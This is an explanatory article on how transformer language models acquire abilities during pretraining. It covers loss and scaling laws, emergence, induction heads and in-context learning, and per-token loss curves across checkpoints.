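# How Transformers Acquire Abilities During Training: Learning Dynamics and the Loss Landscape

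## What is being explained, and the terms needed

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. It starts with random internal settings. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts these settings step by step to improve the probabilities, and the model acquires almost all of its abilities in the process. Researchers who study training dynamics follow a model through these steps to find out what changes inside it, when, and why.

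Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a model's average prediction error falls along a smooth curve during training, regular enough that the early part roughly predicts the later part. Particular abilities often improve less smoothly. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, prompted small models with a sequence that broke off just before the end of its second repetition. The correct continuation stayed very improbable until some point in training, then became likely between one saved copy of the model and the next. The questions are how such abrupt changes can produce so smooth a curve, and whether they are really as abrupt as they look.

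### Next-token prediction and loss

Text enters the model as tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, which in the experiments of Kaplan and colleagues had 50,257 entries. At each position the model outputs a probability for every entry. The loss on a token is

loss = −ln p(correct next token),

and because the logarithm is the natural one, the unit is the nat. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0. A model that spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 nats, which is roughly where training begins. Each doubling of the probability takes off 0.69 nats, whether it goes from 0.001 to 0.002 or from 0.4 to 0.8. Average loss is the mean of this quantity over many tokens, usually from text outside the training set.

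### Gradient descent and the loss landscape

The settings that training adjusts are the model's parameters, millions or billions of numbers that determine how the network gets from input to output. At each training step, gradient descent takes a batch of text, computes the average loss on it, and works out how that loss would respond to a tiny change in each parameter. The list of these responses is the gradient. Every parameter then moves a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

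θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old)).

Here θ is the set of all the parameters, ∇L is the gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Language models are mostly trained with refinements of this rule, such as Adam, which scales each parameter's update using a running record of its past gradients.

The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the parameters. Each setting of the parameters is a point, the loss there is its height, and training traces a mostly downhill path. The picture of hills and valleys is useful but comes from three dimensions. A model with a hundred million parameters has a hundred million directions, and the loss can be steep along a few of them and almost flat along the rest.

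The average loss is a mean over tokens, so its gradient is the mean of the per-token gradients. A step that lowers the average can therefore raise the loss on some tokens, and a rare kind of token has little effect on the parameter update.

### Checkpoints and the Pythia models

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters saved at a given training step. Most developers publish only the last one, which doesn't show how the model changed during training. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released intermediate checkpoints for 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each size once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. The eight models trained on each version received the same data in the same order, and anyone can reconstruct the batch used at any step.

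Each run lasted 143,000 steps of 2,097,152 tokens, about 300 billion tokens in all. Biderman and colleagues saved the model at the start, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then at every thousandth step, which makes 154 checkpoints. The Pythia suite has since grown to include smaller models and repeated runs from different random starting points; Baherwani and colleagues used ten runs at each of five sizes. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) combined Pythia with the more recent OLMo and LLM360 models, whose developers also published checkpoints.

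The spacing between checkpoints limits what anyone can claim about how suddenly an ability forms. After step 1,000, neighbouring Pythia checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, so an ability that formed over 500 steps can look the same as one that formed over five. Researchers often test even fewer checkpoints to save computing time. For example, *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads come to handle ambiguous words, covers all 154 checkpoints for a 14-million-parameter model but only 20 for the larger ones.

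### Inside a transformer

Pythia models, like nearly all current language models, are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each position in the text. The vector begins as a representation of the token at that position. Each layer adds something to it, and after the last layer the network converts the result into probabilities for the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its analysis on this running sum, called the residual stream.

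Attention heads and MLPs do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a set of weights over the current position and the earlier ones, its attention pattern, and adds a correspondingly weighted mix of what it finds there. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that works on one position at a time and transforms what has already arrived. If h is the vector entering a layer, Liu and colleagues give the layer's work as

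h′ = h + Attn(LN(h)),
h(next) = h′ + MLP(LN(h′)),

where Attn is the combined output of the layer's heads and LN is a normalisation that keeps the numbers in a standard range. Pythia departs from this slightly: its attention heads and MLPs work side by side on the same h. The smallest model in the original release has 6 layers of 8 heads, so 48 heads in all, and the largest has 36 layers of 40, or 1,440.

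A circuit is a set of heads and MLPs that together carry out an identifiable computation. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a claim about a circuit as a causal claim. This is the right standard, because a head can have a suggestive attention pattern and contribute nothing to the prediction. The usual test is ablation, in which a researcher replaces a component's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and measures how much worse the predictions become. The results need care because later components compute from the sum of contributions to the residual stream, so removing one head also changes what those components do. A small effect also does not prove that a head was doing nothing, since another head may have been doing the same job.

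Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Baherwani and colleagues copied attention patterns from the first checkpoint that had an ability into the checkpoint before it, and this recovered most of the missing performance.

### Scaling laws

The smooth side of the puzzle has a standard formula. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, write it as

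L(a) = k a^(−α) + E.

In the formula L = E + k a^(−α), L is the average loss, and a is the number of training steps, the amount of data or the size of the model, whichever is being increased. As a grows, the loss flattens out towards E. The term k a^(−α) is the part of the loss that more training, data or size can still remove. The constant k sets the scale of this term, and the exponent α sets how fast it shrinks. Doubling a multiplies the term by 2^(−α).

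Kaplan and colleagues fitted their data without the constant E. Their exponent for model size was about 0.076, which means that doubling the number of parameters cut the whole loss by about 5 per cent. Some of their trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, but they accepted that the loss would have to level off before it reached zero. Text is partly unpredictable. After "my sister's name is", for example, even a perfect predictor has to divide probability among many names. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore added E and interpreted it as the entropy of natural text, the loss that an ideal predictor would still have.

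Estimating that constant is harder than the formula suggests. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann's data points from a published chart and fitted them again, with N for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens:

L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366.

For Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the two fractions are about 0.08 nats each, so the model's estimated loss is about 0.16 nats above the floor. The original fit gave a floor of 1.69 nats, which was 0.12 nats too low because the fitting program had stopped too early. That difference is about three-quarters of Chinchilla's estimated distance from the floor, so E is safer to treat as an extrapolation than as a measured property of language.

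The meaning of E also depends on what a measures. When a is the number of training steps, the model's size stays fixed, and E includes the loss that a model of that size could never remove. The formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to training curves has a separate term for this loss. That term depends on the number of parameters and does not shrink with more steps.

### How an average can hide an ability

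Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.01 at one checkpoint and 0.5 at a later one. This is a large change for anyone using the model, which goes from almost never being right to being right half the time. The loss on that token falls by 3.9 nats, from −ln 0.01 = 4.6 to −ln 0.5 = 0.7. If one token in a thousand depends on the same ability and the loss on the other 999 stays the same, the average loss falls by 3.9/1000, or about 0.004 nats.

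A drop of 0.004 nats would be too small to see on a plot that runs from 11 nats down to 2. Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses off the Chinchilla chart only to within about 0.01 nats. But 0.004 nats is a nontrivial improvement for a large model. By their fit, doubling Chinchilla's training data would lower its average loss by only 0.017 nats.

The average would fall by the same amount if all thousand tokens improved by 0.004 nats each, but then every probability would rise by only about 0.4 per cent and no new ability would appear. We cannot distinguish these two cases from the average loss alone. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) argues that abrupt changes are frequent but that averaging over all the data hides them, because many drops at different times add up to a smooth curve. Smooth parts would also produce a smooth average,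 so showing that abrupt changes are present requires examining the parts separately. Occasionally a change is large enough to see in the average itself. For example, induction heads, which continue a sequence by finding its earlier occurrence, form early in training and leave a visible bump in the loss.

### Two questions behind the word "emergence"

The literature often calls the sudden arrival of an ability "emergence", and the word covers two different comparisons. Wei and colleagues, whose 2022 paper made it popular, called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", as quoted in *Emergence* (2025). That is a comparison between models, usually after each has finished training. Following one model from checkpoint to checkpoint is another matter. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, put the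 two side by side when they wrote of capabilities that abruptly form or change "as models train or increase in scale". (Some authors also use "emergent" for any ability that nobody explicitly trained for, as *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out, which concerns neither comparison.)

The distinction between changes during training and changes across model sizes matters because a jump in one can look like a jump in the other. In the repetition task of Baherwani and colleagues, models of the same size acquired the ability at very different steps depending on their random starting point, and some of the smallest never acquired it. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten runs succeeded, and larger models acquired the ability earlier on average. Someone who tested only the finished models, with one run per size, could have concluded that the ability switches on at a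 certain size. In these experiments, size affected how early and how reliably runs made the abrupt change. If a small model lacks the ability at the end of training, its final checkpoint cannot show whether more training would have produced it.

Sometimes both comparisons are needed to describe what happened. Biderman and colleagues found that after step 65,000, Pythia models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions whose key terms were more common in the training data. Earlier checkpoints lacked this correlation, and smaller models largely lacked it throughout training. Comparisons across size can also reflect other differences between models. Even in Pythia, the larger models have more layers and heads, and most of them also trained with lower learning rates.

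Part of the abruptness may come from the choice of metric, whichever comparison is being made. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Schaeffer and colleagues' objection that all-or-nothing scores such as exact match turn steady progress into jumps. If an answer has five tokens and the chance of getting each one right rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the chance of getting all five right (taking them as independent) rises from 3 to 59 per cent. Measuring loss avoids this problem, but the same change can look more abrupt on a plot of probability, which Baherwani and colleagues used, than on a plot of loss. In the single-token example, when the loss is halfway down from 4.6 to 0.7 nats, the probability is still only 0.07, so a steady fall in loss would look like a late jump in probability.

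Some uses of the word "emergence" don't imply suddenness. Liu and colleagues define a task's emergence time as the first checkpoint at which accuracy passes a fixed threshold. This definition works for both gradual and sharp improvements, which suits their aim of finding the order in which abilities appear.

Researchers study these questions in several ways. Some track the loss on individual tokens across checkpoints. Others solve gradient descent exactly in networks simple enough to allow it, or measure the shape of the loss landscape around a model's current parameters. Researchers also run tests and ablations on saved checkpoints, and change the training data to see whether an ability then appears earlier, later or not at all.

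## A close study of one ability: induction heads and in-context learning

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic linked the small bump early in the training curves of transformers to the formation of induction heads. They also hypothesized, more broadly, that induction heads might be the mechanism behind most in-context learning in transformers of any size. Later experiments have supported the link to the bump but weakened the case for the broader hypothesis, at least for one of the two meanings of in-context learning.

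In-context learning can mean few-shot learning, where the prompt contains several worked examples of a task, such as countries paired with their capitals, and the model completes a new one. It can also mean that a model predicts tokens late in a text better than tokens near its start, because it has more context to use. Olsson and colleagues chose the second meaning because it covers every use of context and doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. They acknowledged that this definition cannot isolate any particular behaviour.

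### How an induction head works

The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the sequence A B C A B as an example. At the second B, the model has to predict the next token. C followed the first B, so C is a good guess, whatever tokens the letters stand for.

An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key at each position it could attend to, and the attention weight is large where the two match. To predict C, the head at the second B has to attend to the earlier C. But C's vector at first contains nothing about the token before it, so the key at C cannot match a query about B.

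A transformer solves this with two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token, so the vector at C also records that B came before. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second B matches keys that record a preceding B. The head therefore attends to C and raises the probability of C as the next token. An ordinary one-layer transformer cannot do this because it has no earlier head to supply the information about the preceding token.

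The same rule works for tokens that the model has never seen together, so it can be tested on random sequences. Olsson and colleagues generated 25 random tokens, repeated the sequence four times, and measured how much attention each head gave to the token that had followed the current token in earlier repeats. The average of these attention weights is the head's prefix-matching score. A score near 1 means that nearly all the head's attention goes to those tokens. A separate copying score measures whether the head's output favours the token it attends to. A head that scores high on both counts as an induction head, even if nobody has worked out its circuit from the parameters.

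In small models the two-head description is good but incomplete. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested it in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. He replaced the attention pattern of a previous-token head with a perfect one, which avoided 99 per cent of the increase in loss that removing the head would have caused. For the induction head, an idealised pattern avoided about 65 per cent of the increase. Letting that pattern match two preceding tokens instead of one avoided another 10 per cent.

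### What changed during training

The study covered 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads. The small models had one to six layers, some with MLPs and some with attention heads only, and the researchers saved 200 checkpoints of each over about 10 billion tokens. A separate series of full-scale models ran from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. To measure in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues used

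in-context learning score = L₅₀₀ − L₅₀,

where L₅₀₀ and L₅₀ are the mean losses on the 500th and 50th tokens of a text. The score is negative when context helps, and the researchers usually quote its size without the sign.

The size of the in-context learning score was below 0.15 nats early in training, then rose to about 0.4 nats within a short window and stayed there. A gap of 0.4 nats means the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. In the same window, prefix-matching scores rose sharply and the loss curve showed its bump, a stretch where the loss fell faster than just before or after. None of these changes happened in the one-layer models.

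Olsson and colleagues place the transition between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, though they give 1 to 3 billion in their notes on the small models. No scheduled change to the training procedure explained it. The learning rate increased until 1.5 billion tokens, but the planned reduction in weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, came only after the small models had gone through the transition. Small models trained only on books also went through the transition.

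The bump is visible because repetition is common in text. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) counted the training tokens that an induction head could in principle predict because they complete a pair already seen in the same context. These made up 31.7 per cent of all tokens in their sample of the Pile.

### Following ten thousand tokens

To find out which predictions had changed, Olsson and colleagues ran every checkpoint on the same 10,000 texts and recorded the loss on one token from each. They picked the tokens at random and used the same ones for every checkpoint. The 10,000 losses for each checkpoint can be treated as a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions. The twelve small models gave 2,400 points.

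They plotted these points using principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the points differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining difference. Each direction is a list of 10,000 weights, one for each token, so it describes a group of losses that tend to change together. Each checkpoint's positions along these two directions give a point on a flat plot, and each training run becomes a path.

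If the same tokens kept improving in the same proportions, the path would be straight. In every model with more than one layer, the path turned sharply while induction heads were forming, so a different mix of predictions had begun to change. The plot omits the other dimensions, and the turn alone doesn't show what the affected tokens have in common.

Olsson and colleagues looked at the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, which repeats the name "The Dursleys" several times. The name takes up four tokens, ending in "leys". The loss on one later occurrence of "leys" dropped steeply during the transition, as expected if the model had begun to complete the name by copying from its earlier occurrences.

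By contrast, the model's loss on the first "Mrs Potter" rose after the transition. "Mrs" appears twice earlier in the passage, followed both times by "Dursley", so the model gave too much probability to the start of "Dursley". This case is stronger evidence of copying than the other, because many kinds of progress would make a repeated name easier to predict, but few would make a new name harder to predict just where copying gives the wrong answer.

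The researchers called this passage an anecdote, and they also ran a more systematic check. For each small model, they subtracted the 10,000 losses at the start of the transition from those at its end to find the direction in which the predictions had moved. They then removed one head at a time and recorded how the same losses changed. Removing an induction head moved the losses in roughly the opposite direction, as if partly undoing the transition. But in the six-layer model without MLPs, removing a head that was not an induction head had a similar effect, and the researchers could not say what that head did.

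### From co-occurrence to cause

Induction heads and the improvement in the score might appear together because something else produces both. Olsson and colleagues themselves suggested that the window may be when a transformer first learns to combine heads from different layers, and that induction heads may be just one of several mechanisms this makes possible.

To go beyond co-occurrence, they changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. In their "smeared key" models, the key at position j is a mixture of the usual key there and the key from the position before:

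k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁.

Each head learns its own s, a number between 0 and 1. In the sequence A B C A B, the key at C now contains some information about B from the start of training, so the induction head no longer needs a previous-token head. With smeared keys, one-layer models showed the improvement in the score that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models showed it sooner, as predicted if induction heads drive the improvement.

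This is stronger evidence because the researchers changed one thing and the two measurements moved together. It also counts against the common-cause explanation in small models, since a model with one attention layer went through the transition even though it cannot combine heads across layers. However, a smeared key gives every head access to the previous token, which could help any mechanism that uses that information. Olsson and colleagues concluded only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning. In larger models, other mechanisms could form at the same time or take over later.

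The ablations gave more direct evidence. The researchers first ran a model normally and saved all its attention patterns. They then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and every head's attention fixed to its saved pattern. Later heads therefore attended to the same places, and only the information they moved could change. In the small attention-only models, nearly all of the in-context learning score came from induction heads. In small models with MLPs, removing the heads also reduced the score, but it is hard to assign a share to each head because MLPs transform the output of several heads together.

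The compute needed for ablations grows faster than model size, and Olsson and colleagues ran none on their full-scale models. They also had only 14 or 15 checkpoints per model, spaced at doubling intervals. In the four smaller full-scale models, the relevant checkpoints fall at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens. Only one lies inside the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is too few to show how sudden the changes were. They rated their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as "medium" and correlational.

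Another problem is that the score is very unlikely to track how well a model picks up a new task from a prompt, since after the transition it was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. The large model predicted better at every position, but it gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, and subtracting L₅₀ from L₅₀₀ cancels out that early gain.

### Does copying explain few-shot learning?

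If a prompt pairs Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then gives Egypt, a head that only repeats earlier text could not answer "Cairo". To explain this kind of learning, induction heads would have to match and complete patterns more loosely. Olsson and colleagues found heads that do this in their 13-billion-parameter model. One helped with translation by attending to the corresponding word in another language. Another handled lines such as "purple frog: 2", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. It put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. Both heads also scored highly for prefix matching on random tokens. These examples make the broad hypothesis plausible, but a few selected heads cannot show how much few-shot learning depends on induction heads.

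Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared two competing explanations of in-context learning, induction heads and function-vector heads, in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. A function-vector head's output represents the task that the examples demonstrate. To find these heads, the researchers averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task, inserted that average while the model processed a prompt whose example answers they had shuffled, and measured how much more probable the correct answer became. A large increase implied that the head had supplied information about the task that the shuffled examples no longer gave.

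The two groups overlapped little. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2 per cent on both measures. But the strongest heads of one kind usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for the other, so removing a batch of induction heads is likely to remove some function-vector heads too. Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by removing induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and then doing the reverse. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads this way lowered few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads did, while removing function-vector heads lowered it considerably.

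The result was reversed when in-context learning was measured as the difference in loss between positions 50 and 500. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage on this measure than removing function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed with size. Much of the apparent conflict with the 2022 study therefore comes from using the term "in-context learning" for both this measure and few-shot accuracy. Model size also contributed, because in the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, both kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy.

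Induction heads could still matter as a step toward function-vector heads. In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appear around step 1,000, while function-vector heads begin to strengthen around step 16,000 and keep strengthening until the end of training. Many heads that ended up as function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier, and the researchers saw no heads change in the opposite direction. They conjectured that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex one. They also considered that these heads might carry out several functions at once and score lower for induction as their attention spreads. Their eight checkpoints per model show that induction heads came first, but not whether they were necessary for function-vector heads to form.

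Şahin and colleagues tested this by training two models of a billion parameters on the same text. For one of them, they excluded from the loss the 31.7 per cent of tokens that induction could predict. That model still received the repeated text as input, but training did little to reward copying it. At step 5,000, it continued a repeated random sequence correctly 13.3 per cent of the time, against 93.7 per cent for the ordinary model. A control run that excluded the same number of randomly chosen tokens reached 93.5 per cent, so the reduced training signal alone does not explain the difference.

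The altered model nevertheless learned tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt. Across 34 such tasks it averaged 19.5 per cent, compared with 20.6 for the ordinary model. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one can appear in the examples by chance, and a model can score by copying it. When Şahin and colleagues removed such examples, the altered model scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model 15.1. Both models began to acquire these tasks at about the same point in training, and function-vector heads formed in the altered model too.

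This is hard to reconcile with the idea that few-shot learning can't begin until induction heads form in a sudden burst. A weaker version of the idea could still be true, because the altered model still had some induction heads, though they were fewer and weaker. A stricter variant, which also ignored near-repeats and cut copying accuracy by 89 per cent relative to the ordinary model, had mixed results. It did worse than the ordinary model on most of the tasks that showed a clear difference under the usual scoring, but better on 16 of 26 when answers that could be copied were removed from the prompt. The main results also come from only one run per condition, and the models get most of these tasks wrong.

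When Şahin and colleagues recomputed the in-context learning score using only tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden rise disappeared, even in the ordinary model. The jump reported in 2022 was therefore real, but it came mostly from models learning to copy.

### Why the heads form abruptly

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied the transition in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, using a task simple enough to analyse in detail. They trained a two-layer, attention-only transformer on prompts that contained two labelled handwritten characters, followed by one of the two again, whose label the model had to predict. Labels changed at random from prompt to prompt, so memorising them did not help. Accuracy first plateaued at 50 per cent, when the model had learned to choose one of the two labels in the prompt but not which one. Then the loss dropped and accuracy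 rose to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

Singh and colleagues divided the circuit into three parts: passing on information about the previous token, matching the query to the right key, and copying the label to the output. Using a method they call clamping, they fixed the activations of chosen parts at the values a working circuit would produce, from the first step of training, and let the model learn the rest. When only copying was left to learn, the loss fell smoothly from the start, with no plateau. When only matching was left, it fell almost as smoothly. When they clamped only the previous-token part, the model still had to learn matching and copying together, and the loss still plateaued and then dropped suddenly, although the drop took about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000.

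On this evidence, the change is abrupt because the parts depend on each other. Attending to the right place and copying what is found there are each of little use without the other. Solvable models of gradient descent show why such dependence produces a plateau. The division into parts also explained differences in timing. Matching took longer to learn when there were more characters to tell apart, and copying took longer when there were more labels. It is an open question whether language models form induction heads in the same three parts, since training on ordinary text rewards many things besides this one task.

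Heads in the same small model could also substitute for one another. Removing its strongest induction head left accuracy at about 98 per cent, and so did removing every other head in that layer instead. One head was also enough to learn the task from scratch, though training took longer. Such redundancy may help explain the uneven results in *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), which tested small public language models by removing only the strongest induction head. This clearly impaired copying in an OPT model and two Pythia models, but the effect was weak or undetectable in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP in the same layer did comparable or greater damage.

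Unusual training text at that moment does not seem to trigger the change. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) estimates how much individual training samples contributed to induction heads and finds the influential ones spread evenly over training, even though the heads' scores jump. When the researchers moved influential samples from earlier or later stages into the transition window, those samples strengthened the heads more than random samples did. This fits the idea that parts improve for a long time before their combination has a visible effect.

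### When the heads form

The date of the transition depends heavily on how the developers train the model. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes B (the number of text sequences per step) and context sizes C (the tokens in each sequence), and added public models of up to 7 billion parameters. They found that the step U at which prefix-matching scores begin to rise follows

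U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62).

Model size made no significant difference. By this formula, doubling the batch size makes the heads appear after 23 per cent fewer steps. But each step uses twice as many tokens, so the model has trained on about 55 per cent more tokens when they appear. This is a good reason not to treat the range of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens as fixed. Pythia's batches contain 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, for which the formula gives about step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens. Yin and Steinhardt's estimate is later, at around step 1,000, but they had few checkpoints, and the formula predicts only where the rise begins.

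Induction heads developed more strongly when the training text contained more repetition. When Aoyama and colleagues raised the share of training passages with repeated word pairs, prefix-matching scores rose faster and ended higher, but the rise did not begin at a significantly different time. Induction heads never formed when contexts were 16 tokens or fewer, which left little room for repetition.

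Factors other than batch and context size may also affect when induction circuits form. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) compares three models in the billion-parameter class. The induction circuit reaches its final size at about 6 billion tokens in a model trained on the Pile, and at 20 to 23 billion in two models trained on DCLM, a collection of web text. The models also differ in ways besides their data, so the cause of the gap is unclear. The paper separates induction from another change in attention, in which many heads come to put most of their weight on the first token of the text. In the DCLM models, that change is halfway complete only after 264 and 419 billion tokens, so "the phase transition in attention" could refer to either change.

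### A link between three fields

Olsson and colleagues thought the transition might serve as a "Rosetta stone" linking learning dynamics, scaling laws and mechanistic interpretability. They compared scaling laws to thermodynamics, which relates temperature and pressure without tracking individual molecules, and interpretability to the study of the molecules. Physicists connected those two levels with statistical mechanics. Induction heads offered a first connection of this kind for neural networks, because a feature of the average loss could be explained by particular attention heads.

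Later experiments support that connection better than they support the hypothesis about in-context learning in general, because the connection depends only on the link between copying and the bump. It also suggested why one-layer transformers do not follow the same scaling law as deeper ones, which Kaplan and colleagues had found earlier. Olsson and colleagues thought the lack of induction heads was a plausible reason. They also expected the transition to correspond to some very large feature of the loss landscape, and other researchers have since pursued this idea by measuring the landscape in small transformers.

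## Observation: the loss curves of individual tokens in pretraining

Olsson and colleagues used the losses on 10,000 tokens to study one ability. Other researchers have recorded such losses without choosing an ability in advance, to see which individual curves make up the smooth average loss curve. They found that the losses on different tokens fall at very different times and that many rise for part of training. Most of these patterns recur when the same model is retrained from a different random initialization.

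### Recording a curve

Researchers obtain per-token loss curves by measuring the loss at every checkpoint on selected tokens from text the model does not train on. Chang, Tu and Bergen (2023), in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters five times, each with a different random start and order of training text. They took 100,000 sequences of 128 tokens from unseen web text and picked ten tokens in each. With 222 checkpoints per run, this gave 1.1 billion losses, or five curves for each of a million tokens.

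Chang and colleagues let the gap between checkpoints grow with the training step t:

gap(t) = 100 + 0.0249 t.

Checkpoints are 100 steps apart at the start of the million-step run and 25,000 apart at the end. After the first several thousand steps, each checkpoint comes about 2.5 to 4 per cent later than the one before, so they are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

Researchers who study other people's models have less choice of checkpoints. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) followed six of Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Their first checkpoint came after about 1 billion tokens for the smallest model and 8 billion for the three largest. They reported that everything they examined changed steadily, with no phase change, but the largest models had probably formed their induction heads before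 the first measurement.

How sudden a drop in loss looks also depends on the scale of the time axis. Suppose the loss on one token falls between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of a million-step run, and the loss on another falls between steps 400,000 and 800,000. On a linear axis, the first drop takes up a thousandth of the width and looks sudden, while the second looks gradual. On a logarithmic axis, the two drops are equally wide.

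Single-token losses are also noisy. Chang and colleagues smoothed each curve by fitting 25 joined straight segments to it on a logarithmic time axis. If the segments are equally long on that axis, the step count grows by at least 40 per cent over each one. A change that looks sudden near step 100,000 could therefore have taken 40,000 steps.

Finally, the choice of tokens affects the result. Chang and colleagues used contexts of at most 127 tokens, too few to show a model learning to use information from several pages back. Xia and colleagues used 102,350 tokens from 50 book excerpts, though they saw similar patterns in Wikipedia text and film subtitles.

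### Five measures of a million curves

Chang and colleagues summarised the curves with five measures. They then tested how well simple features of the text predicted each one.

| Measure | Definition | Agreement between runs (correlation) | Variance explained by token frequency | Variance explained by all six text features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final loss | Mean loss over the last quarter of training | 0.98 | 26.8% | 61.2% |
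| Variability within a run | Standard deviation of the loss over the last quarter | 0.65 | 24.8% | 31.5% |
| Age of acquisition | Logarithm of the step at which the fitted loss is first halfway from chance to its minimum | 0.84 | 76.3% | 78.1% |
| Forgettability | Sum of all the rises along the fitted curve | 0.79 | 8.3% | 27.2% |
| Variability between runs | Mean squared distance between the fitted curves of different runs | 0.80 (between sets of three runs) | 19.5% | 28.1% |

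If a fitted loss falls from 10 nats to 4, rises to 6 and then falls to 3, its forgettability is 2 nats. The age of acquisition is one estimate of a token's learning time.

The curves for a given token were very similar across runs. Typically, a token's curve in one run was closer to its curve in another run than 99.93 per cent of other tokens' curves were. Some of this similarity arises because some tokens are harder to predict and so have a higher loss overall. The correlations for age of acquisition and forgettability are better evidence that the timing of learning and the rises in loss repeat across runs. The small fluctuations late in training were the least consistent.

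Token frequency is by far the best predictor of the age of acquisition, because a common token can count as acquired once the model has learned its frequency, well before the model can tell from the context when to expect it. A model that has learned how common each token is but ignores the context has a loss of −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats, on a token that makes up 1 per cent of the text. Chance-level loss with this vocabulary is 10.8 nats, so if the token's loss eventually reaches 1 nat, the halfway point is 5.9 nats, which the model has already passed.

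Learning token frequencies raises the loss on rare tokens. If a token occurs once in 200,000, a model that predicts by frequency has a loss of 12.2 nats on it, which is worse than chance. We would therefore expect some of the early rises in the curves from a model that is correctly learning which tokens are rare.

The measure can also count a token as acquired early when the model never learned to predict it, because it compares each curve with its own minimum. Chang and colleagues looked at 122 tokens that were very improbable given the four tokens before them but seemed to have been acquired very early. For 96 per cent of these, the model never improved on chance by more than 5 per cent.

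Local context predicts a token's final loss and forgettability better than it predicts when the model learns the token. Beyond what token frequency explains, the probability of a token given the previous four adds only 0.1 percentage points to the explained variance in age of acquisition. It adds 32.5 points for final loss and 14.9 for forgettability, more than frequency itself explains. Tokens that are more likely given the words just before them end with lower losses, and their losses rise less during training.

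The remaining features have small effects. The model learns tokens with longer contexts later and less stably, but reaches lower final losses on them. When the words in the context are common, it learns earlier and more stably but ends with slightly higher losses, perhaps because everyday situations constrain the next token less. Fragments that continue a word reach low losses, but their curves rise and fall more than those of whole words.

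### From word frequency to longer patterns

An n-gram model predicts each word from the n − 1 words before it by counting sequences in the training text. A unigram model uses only word frequency, and a bigram model uses one preceding word. In Chang and colleagues' runs, the token losses were most similar to those of a unigram model around step 1,000, and then to those of bigram, 3-gram, 4-gram and 5-gram models in turn.

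The text the models generated fits this order. At step 100, 99.8 per cent of the output tokens were "the", a comma or a full stop. By step 1,000, 86.5 per cent of the completions contained the phrase "of the first". By step 10,000, most sentences were coherent.

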